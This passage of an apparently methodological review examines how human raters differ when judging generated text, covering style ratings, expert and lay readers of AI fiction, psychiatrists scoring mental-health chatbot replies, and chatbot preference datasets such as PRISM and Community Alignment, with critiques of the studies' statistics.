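For the final experiment, Dethlefs and colleagues switched to generated text. In a new study, 242 people in the United States rated 1,702 texts, about seven each. The texts were among the top-ranked outputs of four generators, including SPaRKy, that were not built to vary their style. The table gives the correlation between people's scores and the scores the cluster model predicted.

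| Scale | SPaRKy | BAGEL | pCRU | CRF (global) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquialism | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Naturalness | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Politeness | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Ten of these twelve correlations are higher than the model achieved on the human-written texts, which is odd because the model was being applied to a new kind of text. One possible reason is how it chose a cluster. The formula compares a text's words, parts of speech and ratings with those of each cluster. If the text's ratings were the same ones the model then had to predict, its input already included part of the answer.

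The paper also describes the results as predictions for known users. But the first study had only 167 raters, so at least 75 of the 242 must have been new, and any ratings the model had from them must have come from the second study.

Dethlefs and colleagues conclude that people can recognise the styles. The correlations support this, to the extent that they can be trusted, but the researchers did not generate a text meant to be polite and check whether raters found it politer than the usual output. They also did not test whether people prefer texts chosen for their own cluster. To test that, each rater would have to compare two wordings of the same content, one ranked first for the rater's own cluster and one ranked first for another cluster.

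## Experts and lay readers: stories and mental-health replies

Researchers can also group raters by their training. In work on fiction, trained writers and general readers choose different texts. But experts can disagree with one another, as three psychiatrists consistently did when they rated the same chatbot replies. A developer may therefore need to know more than whether a text is for experts or lay readers.

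### Five collections of stories

Comparisons of fiction by people and by language models have given conflicting results. Lay readers have sometimes preferred the AI texts, while literary critics have strongly preferred the human ones. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suspected that differences between readers explain much of this conflict. They reanalysed five public collections of 1,471 stories in total, with scores from 101 readers. The table's last column shows how often readers preferred the AI text in the four collections that Marco and colleagues plotted.

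| Texts | Human authors | Readers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses of about 80 words | Contributors to film databases | 68 business students | 58% |
| 1,056 stories from short prompts | Ordinary writers | 10 crowd workers | – |
| 65 stories about a fight with a pterodactyl | Writing students | 10 writing students | 23% |
| 180 synopses of imaginary films, about 600 words | The novelist Patricio Pron | 6 literary experts | 13% |
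| 48 stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words | Authors in *The New Yorker* | 7 critics and writers | 2% |

These texts differ in much more than wording. Even the pterodactyl stories, which all answer the same prompt, have different plots and jokes, so a reader may prefer one for what happens in it rather than for its wording.

Marco and colleagues computed 17 features of each story:

| Group | Features |
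|---|---|
| Coherence | Number of topics; overlap between neighbouring sentences in the people and things they mention; similarity of neighbouring sentences in meaning; similarity of topics across the whole text |
| Predictability | Probability of the text according to a language model |
| Readability | SMOG index, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, based on the number of long words |
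| Sentiment | Average tone; variation in tone; how often the dominant emotion changes |
| Style | Sentence length; variation in sentence length ("sentence rhythm"); depth of sentence structure; deepest nesting of clauses; variety of vocabulary; number of kinds of rhetorical device |
| Themes | How evenly the text spreads over its themes ("topic entropy"); how closely the themes are connected |

They estimated each reader's priorities in four steps.

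1. Add up the scores the reader gave a story on all criteria, and rescale the totals so that the reader's lowest is 0 and highest is 1.
2. Take every two stories that the reader scored differently, and subtract one story's features from the other's.
3. Train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict from these differences which story the reader preferred.
4. Calculate each feature's importance, which is how much splitting the data on that feature helps the trees to separate the two outcomes.

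As in the restaurant study, learning from pairs removes the effect of leniency.

Marco and colleagues then sorted the 101 sets of importance values into two clusters, without using information about who was an expert. Most of the business students and crowd workers ended up in one cluster, and most of the critics and professional writers in the other. The writing students were split between the two. In the mostly lay cluster, the important features included sentence length, sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, so Marco and colleagues call these readers surface-focused. Topic entropy, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and sentiment mattered more in the mostly expert cluster, whose readers they call holistic.

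Importance values have no sign, so a reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them would both get a high value for sentence length and could land in the same cluster. The same could happen to crowd workers with opposite preferences in the method of Dethlefs and colleagues. Marco and colleagues looked at the texts each group favoured to find the direction of its preferences. The AI synopses that the business students often preferred had longer sentences than the human ones (28 words against 25 on average) and deeper structures. Marco and colleagues also conclude that these readers like a rich vocabulary, but they base this on average vocabulary scores of −239 for the AI synopses and −646 for the human ones. There must have been an error in the calculation, because the measure divides one count by another and cannot be negative.

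A more serious problem is that the experts and the lay readers never scored the same stories. A feature can look important only if it varies among the stories a person read. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful than Pron's (an average sentiment of 0.78 against 0.05), and their tone varied less. A critic who preferred Pron for his ideas would therefore appear to care about sentiment. The differences between the two profiles may come from the stories as much as from the readers. The writing students, who did split between the clusters, read only 13 stories each, which is very few for estimating 17 priorities.

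There is also no evidence that the profiles predict new judgements. Marco and colleagues tested each reader's own model, not the two profiles, on pairs of stories held out of its training. They plot the accuracy for each collection and report that random forests did better than logistic regression, a simpler method that gives every feature a fixed weight. Even this test may be too easy, because the stories in the held-out pairs may also have appeared in training pairs. A model trained on a reader's preferences for story 1 over story 2 and story 2 over story 3 can often rank stories 1 and 3 correctly without having learned anything that applies to other stories. Marco and colleagues report no cross-testing between experts and lay readers.

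### Trained writers and general readers judge the same prose

Experts and lay readers can be compared fairly only if they judge the same texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports such a comparison, using imitations of 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writer received twenty samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the content. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. Because both texts in a pair followed the same summary, they were much closer to being alternative wordings of the same content than the stories were, though each writer or model could still invent details.

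In a second condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They paired each model's excerpt with the three human imitations of the same author.

The 28 writers also served as expert readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online. Three expert readers and about twenty general readers judged each pair of texts without knowing who or what wrote them. They chose the better-written text. In a separate task, they saw the author's original beside the pair and chose the text closer to it in style. Together, the readers made 10,920 choices. The table shows how often each group chose the AI text.

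| AI text | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| | Closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |
| | Closer in style | 74% | 80% |

Leniency cannot explain these differences, since everyone chose between two texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues used logistic regressions to test whether the effect of a text's source on readers' choices depended on the type of reader, with standard errors that account for repeated choices by the same reader. For writing quality, this interaction was significant with both prompted texts (χ² = 46.9, 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001) and fine-tuned ones (χ² = 16.0, 1 degree of freedom, p < 0.001). For style, the evidence for an interaction was strong with prompted texts (p < 0.001) and weaker with fine-tuned ones (p = 0.021).

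The reported odds ratios exaggerate the preferences. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that the trained writers had a six- to eight-fold preference for human prose over the prompted AI texts. On quality, however, they chose the human text 73% of the time, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1. The regression counts every choice twice, once for the chosen text and once for the rejected one, which roughly squares the odds.

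The standard errors also account only for variation among readers, although each fine-tuned model contributed just one excerpt. When judging quality, readers chose the AI text more often than not for 28 of the 30 authors, which is reassuring. But seven in eight of those choices came from general readers, so the result is little evidence of how far the trained writers' preference extends to other texts.

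An earlier analysis of the same experiment, with fewer lay readers, found no significant difference between expert and lay judgments of the fine-tuned texts' quality. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used 131 lay judges and reduced the choices for each pair to a majority vote. The AI text won 62% of the expert votes and 69% of the lay votes. With only 90 pairs, the test could easily miss a gap of that size. The larger sample of individual choices showed a gap of 12 percentage points.

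The judges' written reasons suggest that the two groups used different criteria. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges mostly praised texts that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax, and more often pointed to particular lines. One lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The difference between the groups fits the contrast between surface-focused and holistic readers, and here both groups had read the same texts.

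Once fine-tuning had removed most of the detectable signs of AI writing, the trained writers also chose the AI text more often than the human text. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, those with higher detector scores were less likely to be chosen by trained writers, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. General readers were much less sensitive to whatever the detector picked up.

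The groups differed in more than training. The writers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the writers may have read more carefully. They also judged prose by people from programmes like their own, and may have favoured a style that those programmes teach.

The trained writers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted texts, Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.41 for the writers and 0.08 for the general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI text, these values mean that two writers picked the same text about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%. The general readers slightly preferred AI prose overall, but they often disagreed about which text was better. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so this disagreement could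 come from either varied tastes or hasty choices.

### Three psychiatrists rate chatbot replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found much less agreement among psychiatrists than the creative-writing experiment found among its experts. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models produced 360 replies. After spending 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, three certified psychiatrists (P1, P2 and P3) scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria without knowing which model had written it.

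Like the stories, the replies differed in content, so a psychiatrist who gave one a low score might have objected to the advice, the tone or both.

Agreement was low on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Differences in leniency or preference can both lower it. Most averages were near 4, as in the crowd ratings of style, so the correlation was probably also low because the replies differed little. On average, a psychiatrist's score was about half a point from the mean of the three.

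Jafari and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether some psychiatrists scored higher than others. This is a paired test for three or more raters. For each reply, it ranks the raters by the score they gave, from 1 for the lowest to $k$ for the highest, and tied raters share the average of their ranks. If nobody tends to score higher than the others, each rater's mean rank $\bar R_j$ should be close to $(k+1)/2$, which is 2 for three raters. With $n$ replies and no ties, the test statistic is

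$$\chi^2 = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

With three raters, chance alone would produce a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time. Jafari and colleagues obtained 187.1 (p < 0.001).

Like the paired t-test on the restaurant ratings, this result reflects how high each rater scores, not which replies each rater prefers. If P1 always scored one point above P2, and P2 one point above P3, all three would put the replies in the same order. Their mean ranks would still be 3, 2 and 1, and χ² would be 720, the maximum for 360 replies.

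The most lenient psychiatrist (P1) gave an average score of 4.19 over all criteria, and the strictest (P3) gave 3.64. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 1.25, which is large by the usual conventions.

### Where the psychiatrists used different criteria

The averages for each criterion show that P3 was not strict about everything.

| Criterion | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
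| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = no foreseeable harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |

P3 scored an average of 0.88 points below P1 on the first six criteria but 0.43 points above P1 on the two harm scales, so a general tendency to score low cannot explain both differences. Across all eight scales, P3 averaged 0.55 points below P1.

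Jafari and colleagues' rubric defines a harm score of 5 as no foreseeable harm, and the psychiatrists had the rubric on screen while rating. But Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores mean more harm, and conclude that P3 considered the replies both more dangerous and less helpful. If P3 followed the rubric, P3 considered the replies safer and less empathetic than the other two raters did.

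The raters' criteria differed most clearly on boundaries, meaning how well a reply explains what an AI cannot do and when to seek professional help. P3 gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. For P1, it was enough that the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that P1 scored 4 on this criterion, P3 gave 163 a 2. Random error could hardly produce such a regular pattern; the two raters interpreted the same words differently, as the forecasters did with "by evening".

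The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries had a slightly positive intraclass correlation (0.09), so their rankings of the replies agreed slightly, if they were related at all. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can fall below zero even when raters don't prefer opposite replies, if they use very different parts of the scale, as P1 and P3 did.

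The psychiatrists also differed in how closely their empathy and boundaries scores were related, with correlations of 0.40 for P1, 0.90 for P2 and 0.05 for P3. Leniency cannot explain this, because it does not affect correlations. P2 ranked the replies in nearly the same order on both criteria, perhaps because one overall impression determined both scores. P3's low correlation may not mean that P3 regarded the two qualities as unrelated, because 92% of P3's boundaries scores were identical, which left almost no variation for empathy to correlate with.

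In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. P1 first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, P2 whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and P3 whether it suited people from different cultures and circumstances. These priorities help explain some of the scores, but the interviewers had asked the psychiatrists why their ratings differed, and that question can lead people to cite principles for choices they made for other reasons. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so it is unknown whether they would give the same scores again.

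### What expertise settles

Training can teach people to notice the same things. The writers often objected to the same overwritten passages, and a psychiatrist is better placed than most readers to recognise dangerous advice. But expertise does not determine how much each quality should count. The psychiatrists had the same rubric and had practised together, yet they took different, reasonable positions: P1 accepted a referral to a professional where P3 wanted an explicit disclaimer.

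Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each position is in their profession. Many psychiatrists may share P3's demand for a disclaimer, or it may be P3's own rule. This uncertainty comes from the choice of raters, which matters in any evaluation.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice or discussion would remove the disagreement, because one of the raters would have to give up a clinical philosophy. A better rubric might still reduce it. The existing rubric describes a boundaries score of 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which leaves no obvious score for a reply that lacks a disclaimer but does not overstep. If the rubric had separate questions about whether the reply contained a disclaimer and whether it recommended professional help, P1 and P3 would probably have given the same answers, though they would still have disagreed about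 how much a missing disclaimer matters.

Averaging their scores does not resolve that disagreement. For the 163 replies that P1 scored 4 and P3 scored 2, the average is 3. On the rubric, a 3 means a partial disclaimer with mildly over-directive advice, a description neither psychiatrist chose.

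## People comparing chatbot answers

Developers train reward models on people's choices between chatbot answers, so the collections of these judgements are much larger than the psychiatrists'. Most of these raters compare answers side by side, so it hardly matters how lenient each rater is. But the answers usually also differ in content, so only some of the collections give evidence about wording.

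### Different values and different phrasing

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators repeatedly chose the best of four answers. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers.

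The answers differ in content by design. A language model wrote three of the four opening answers together, with instructions to make them express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. One answer might offer the support of faith, and another might advise that healing takes time. Someone who prefers the first is probably responding to its religious content rather than its wording.

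The Infinity-Chat collection, from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to alternative wordings. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the answers formed two main groups. The larger group centred on the idea that time is a river, and the smaller on the idea that time is a weaver. Two answers from the same group express much the same idea in different words.

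Each of 50 open-ended requests had ten pairs of answers, and 25 people compared each pair. They often disagreed, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But these results don't separate pairs that share an idea from pairs that don't.

A nearly even split between two answers is ambiguous. If 13 people choose one and 12 choose the other, they may have firm but opposing preferences, or they may not care and have picked at random.

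### What the raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of why raters disagree. It starts from the individual judgements behind two datasets whose publishers had previously released only combined labels.

In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether their favourite was significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues subtracted one answer's score from the other's and treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

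A pair of answers counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

Chance alone could produce a figure like 39%. If everyone preferred the same answer in each pair, but each rater accidentally picked the other one 12% of the time, all four raters would agree on only 0.88⁴ + 0.12⁴, or about 60%, of the pairs and split on the other 40%. Slips this frequent are realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time.

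Zhang, Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences, because they could usually find a sensible reason for it. They developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each collection, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each. The table shows how often each cause applied.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
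|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format (paragraphs, lists, headings) | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request that the answers interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
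| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The percentages come from at most 150 pairs per collection, so each could easily be off by several percentage points.

Of the causes of disagreement between raters, format most clearly concerns wording. Length is the most common cause, but longer answers usually contain more information too. For example, when a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference, while the other used 356 words and listed six factors to consider. A rater who chose the longer answer may have preferred it for the advice rather than the length.

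An example from HelpSteer2 comes closer to a pure difference in presentation. A user asked how the Chongqing and Chengdu styles of hot pot differ. One answer was a numbered list arranged by feature, with entries for spiciness, broth ingredients and dipping sauces. The other put each city under its own heading. With three features and two cities there are six facts to convey, and both arrangements have room for all six:

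| Position | Arranged by feature | Arranged by city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chongqing: spiciness | Chongqing: spiciness |
| 2 | Chengdu: spiciness | Chongqing: broth |
| 3 | Chongqing: broth | Chongqing: sauces |
| 4 | Chengdu: broth | Chengdu: spiciness |
| 5 | Chongqing: sauces | Chengdu: broth |
| 6 | Chengdu: sauces | Chengdu: sauces |

The list puts each contrast side by side but never describes either dish in one place. The headings describe each dish in full, but readers have to remember Chongqing's broth when they reach Chengdu's. The same choice arose when SPaRKy compared restaurants. Someone deciding what to order might well prefer the headings, while someone who already knows one of the dishes might prefer the list.

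In an invented example, one rater scores the list 4 and the headings 2, and another scores them 3 and 4, so the differences are +2 and −1. The pair counts as diverging because the raters prefer different answers and one preference is significant.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues labelled this pair as a disagreement about format. That is plausible, but it is their interpretation of other people's choices, and it doesn't show that a rater who chose headings would choose them again. Evidence of taste requires the same person to favour the same kind of answer repeatedly. Answers that differ a lot in length or layout may also be hard to compare, which would lead to more accidental choices.

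### A steady liking for long answers

PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, can be used to study raters' habits. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples that matched the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant had about six conversations, about a third of them on controversial subjects. In each conversation, they rated up to four models' answers to their opening message from 1 to 100. The models had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words.

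Participants wrote their own messages, so PRISM can't show how often two people disagree about the same answer. But the answers can be sorted by kind. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this for 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 of the participants. In simplified form, their model for the effect of length is

$$s_{rcj} = \alpha_{rc} + (\beta + u_r + v_{rc})\,x_{rcj} + \dots + e_{rcj}$$

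Here $s_{rcj}$ is the score that rater $r$ gave to answer $j$ in conversation $c$, and $x_{rcj}$ is the answer's length compared with the other answers in that conversation. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average preference for length, $u_r$ is rater $r$'s departure from that average, and $v_{rc}$ is a further departure specific to conversation $c$. The dots stand for other features of the answer, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. The constant $\alpha_{rc}$ absorbs the rater's leniency, so $u_r$ is a rater-by-item interaction, measured for a kind of text instead of a single text.

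On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for how widely each person's scores varied, $\beta$ was 0.23 and the standard deviation of $u_r$ was 0.17. If these personal differences follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal, and about 16% like length almost twice as much as the average person does. Squaring the two numbers gives a rough estimate that the shared preference for length accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores within a conversation, and personal differences in that preference for about 3%.

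People also differed consistently in how they reacted to refusals and disclaimers (a standard deviation of 0.12) and to lists and headings (0.08). A method with fewer statistical assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result for length, but participants' comments support it. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

Participants also found longer answers more factual and informative, so they probably liked them partly for their content. Because of the 50-word limit, the results mostly concern short answers and may be a poor guide to how people choose between an answer of 53 words and one of 356.

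### What country and age explain

Any differences in taste between people might follow familiar lines, such as nationality. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, a representative sample of 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose one of four answers to each. The four were the default answer from the language model Llama 3.3, a balanced answer, and two answers that expressed opposite values.

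Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that the values people prefer differ greatly within each country but hardly differ between countries. Both conclusions need some qualification.

Each person received a score on two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression, based on the average of the answers they chose. But these dimensions covered only 70% of the requests, and the main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which was 61% of choices in the United States. If the requests were evenly divided between the dimensions, an average American's score on each would be based on only about three choices. People who picked at random among the three remaining answers would score away from the centre on both dimensions about 55% of the time, so chance could account for much of the spread.

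Leaving out the default answer also hides a difference between countries:

| Country | Chose the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The gap of 26 percentage points between the United States and India is large for such surveys. Its cause is unclear, because the default answer usually expressed secular or self-expressive values and the participants were also reading in different languages.

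Knowing a person's country still helps little in predicting what they will choose. With the countries weighted equally, people chose the default 49% of the time, so always guessing "not the default" would be right 51% of the time. Guessing "default" for Americans, Italians and French people and "not the default" for Brazilians and Indians would be right 57% of the time. Country accounts for only about 3% of the variation in these choices, because 39% of American choices and 35% of Indian choices went against their own country's majority.

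Smaller gaps between groups can be highly statistically significant yet barely help predict an individual's choices. A large sample makes the estimate of a group's average more precise, but it doesn't reduce the variation among the group's members. With 3,000 people per country, a gap of five percentage points between two countries would be nearly four standard errors, even if each person's 20 choices counted as one. But if the two shares were 47.5% and 52.5%, knowing a person's country would raise the rate of correct guesses about their choices only from 50% to 52.5%.

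Age may affect raters' preferences more than other group differences do. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom hold the same conversation with two chatbots at once and choose the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over, while in Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

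Ranks exaggerate these differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in the share of people who prefer a model can move it several places. Participants also chose their own topics. If younger people asked for different kinds of help, the age groups may have been judging different abilities rather than reacting differently to the same answers.

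Petrova and colleagues asked about communication style separately. The raters seem to have distinguished it somewhat from substance, since Grok 3 came second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for style. The style question combines language, tone, personality and level of detail, so it is far from a test of wording alone.

### Predicting one person's choices

Chen and colleagues tested whether knowing participants' backgrounds helps predict which chatbot answers they prefer. A model fitted to everyone's ratings correctly predicted the participant's preference in 65.8% of pairs of new PRISM answers. Adding demographic information and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, because the model fitted patterns that did not carry over to new people. The result agrees with research on other kinds of judgement. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types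 for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators.

A person's earlier judgements help to predict the scores they give, as Orlikowski and colleagues found when they gave a model each rater's identifier. Much of that gain could come from some raters being more lenient than others. Most of the evidence so far doesn't show that earlier judgements help to predict which answer a person will choose.

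Eldagla and colleagues ran the equivalent of A and B's cross-test. They predicted each person's new choices with a model fitted to that person and with one fitted to a randomly chosen other person. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the two models did about equally well. The person's own model had an advantage of 35 percentage points for A and B's restaurant recommendations, and 40 points in artificial data where Eldagla and colleagues had given the users different tastes.

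Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 people from Community Alignment, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal part of the model changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal part didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, so too little data can't be the whole explanation.

Too little data is a more serious problem in PRISM, where people rated only about 21 opening answers each. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much that person cared about length and eleven other features. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average, and at no more than 0.05 for any feature. These low correlations are consistent with the finding that people differ. When Chen and colleagues simulated participants whose tastes differed as much as their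 model had estimated, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. When they doubled the differences, no feature's correlation was above about 0.13. Six conversations per person are enough to show that tastes vary across a large group, but too few to identify each person's tastes.

Personal information added very little to the predictions. The most useful kind was what people had written in other conversations about the length or format of answers, which raised accuracy by 0.13 points. Switching to a better general model raised it by 1.11 points.

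An experiment with the same participants had a similar result. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of them back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One had been further trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another had also been trained on the participant's own. People preferred both to the original model, but they only slightly preferred the personal version to the general one. The personal version had only a few conversations from 2023 to learn from, and some participants' tastes may have changed since.

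The contrast with A and B is less surprising because the groups judged different things. A and B compared recommendations that expressed the same facts, so little except the wording could influence their preferences. Chatbot users choose between answers that may also differ in accuracy, advice, values and length, so a consistent dislike of relative clauses could easily go unnoticed.

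## Comparing the studies: taste, strictness or chance

A and B's tastes in wording were easy to detect, while Eldagla and colleagues found almost no evidence of personal taste in thousands of choices between chatbot answers. These results need not conflict, because people judged different things and the designs could detect different effects. In the table, leniency "cancels" where the analysis uses choices or differences between one person's scores. The last column shows whether the design can separate a rater-by-item interaction from random error.

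| Study | Raters | Same content? | What they judged | Leniency | Interaction or error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant texts (Walker and colleagues) | 2 | Yes | Overall quality, 1–5 | Cancels | Yes, by cross-testing |
| Travel system (Rambow and colleagues) | 60 | Yes | Clarity, form and fit in one score, 1–5 | Measurable | For systems, not for single sentences |
| Weather phrases (Reiter and Sripada) | 5 writers | Same kind of data | Nothing; their usage shows the meaning | Does not arise | Yes, from repeated use |
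| Style of restaurant texts (Dethlefs and colleagues) | 167 | No | Perceived style, 1–5 | Measurable | Hardly, with 23 texts per rater |
| Stories (Marco and colleagues) | 101 | No | Several criteria, added up | Cancels | Partly, by predicting held-out pairs |
| Imitations of authors (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | 28 writers, 516 general readers | Nearly | Choice between two | Cancels | For groups, not for individuals |
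| Mental-health replies (Jafari and colleagues) | 3 | No | Eight criteria, 1–5 | Measurable | For criteria, not for single replies |
| MultiPref and HelpSteer2 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 3 to 5 per pair | No | Choices, or helpfulness scores | Cancels | No |
| PRISM (Chen and colleagues) | 1,396 | No | Score, 1–100 | Cancels | For kinds of answer |
| Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues) | 3,603 | No | Best of four answers | Cancels | Yes, by cross-testing |

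Only the restaurant and travel studies had people rate texts with the same content, and only the restaurant study, which had two raters, could separate one person's taste for particular wordings from chance. The most direct way to measure chance is to ask people to judge the same texts again, but none of the results in the table comes from doing this. Repeat judgments come instead from research on translations, text labels and chatbot answers.

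### Judging the same text twice

Studies rarely ask raters to judge the same items twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found that 56 of more than 80,000 reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Over half of those concerned machine translation. Many repeated the items in the same session, when people may still remember their first answers. Two of the 56 compared different intervals, and both found that people became less consistent as the interval grew.

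Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest, in which sixteen crowd workers labelled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. Each of four tasks had 50 texts: deciding whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to anything. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

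Translation scores are closer to ratings of wording, because all translations of a sentence should express the same content, although mistranslations do not. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had two groups of people mark the errors in German translations and then score each one from 0 to 100. They asked annotators to repeat the work after two months. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score Japanese translations, some of which appeared twice in the same campaign.

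The table adds the three-day retest of choices between chatbot answers from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

| Source | Judgement | Interval | Same person twice | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Label | Two weeks | 26% of labels changed | 33% of labels differed |
| Kocmi and colleagues | Score, 0–100 | Two months | Correlation of 0.40 | Correlation of 0.48 |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Score, 0–100 | Same campaign | 5.5 to 14.1 points apart | 13.4 to 20.0 points apart |
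| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Choice between two answers | Three days | 32% of choices changed | – |

People often contradicted their own earlier judgements, but the 32% rate is rough because it comes from 75 comparisons by ten people, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Participants kept to the same side in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. That difference makes sense but could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no measure of disagreement between people to compare with the 32%.

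### Correcting for inconsistent raters

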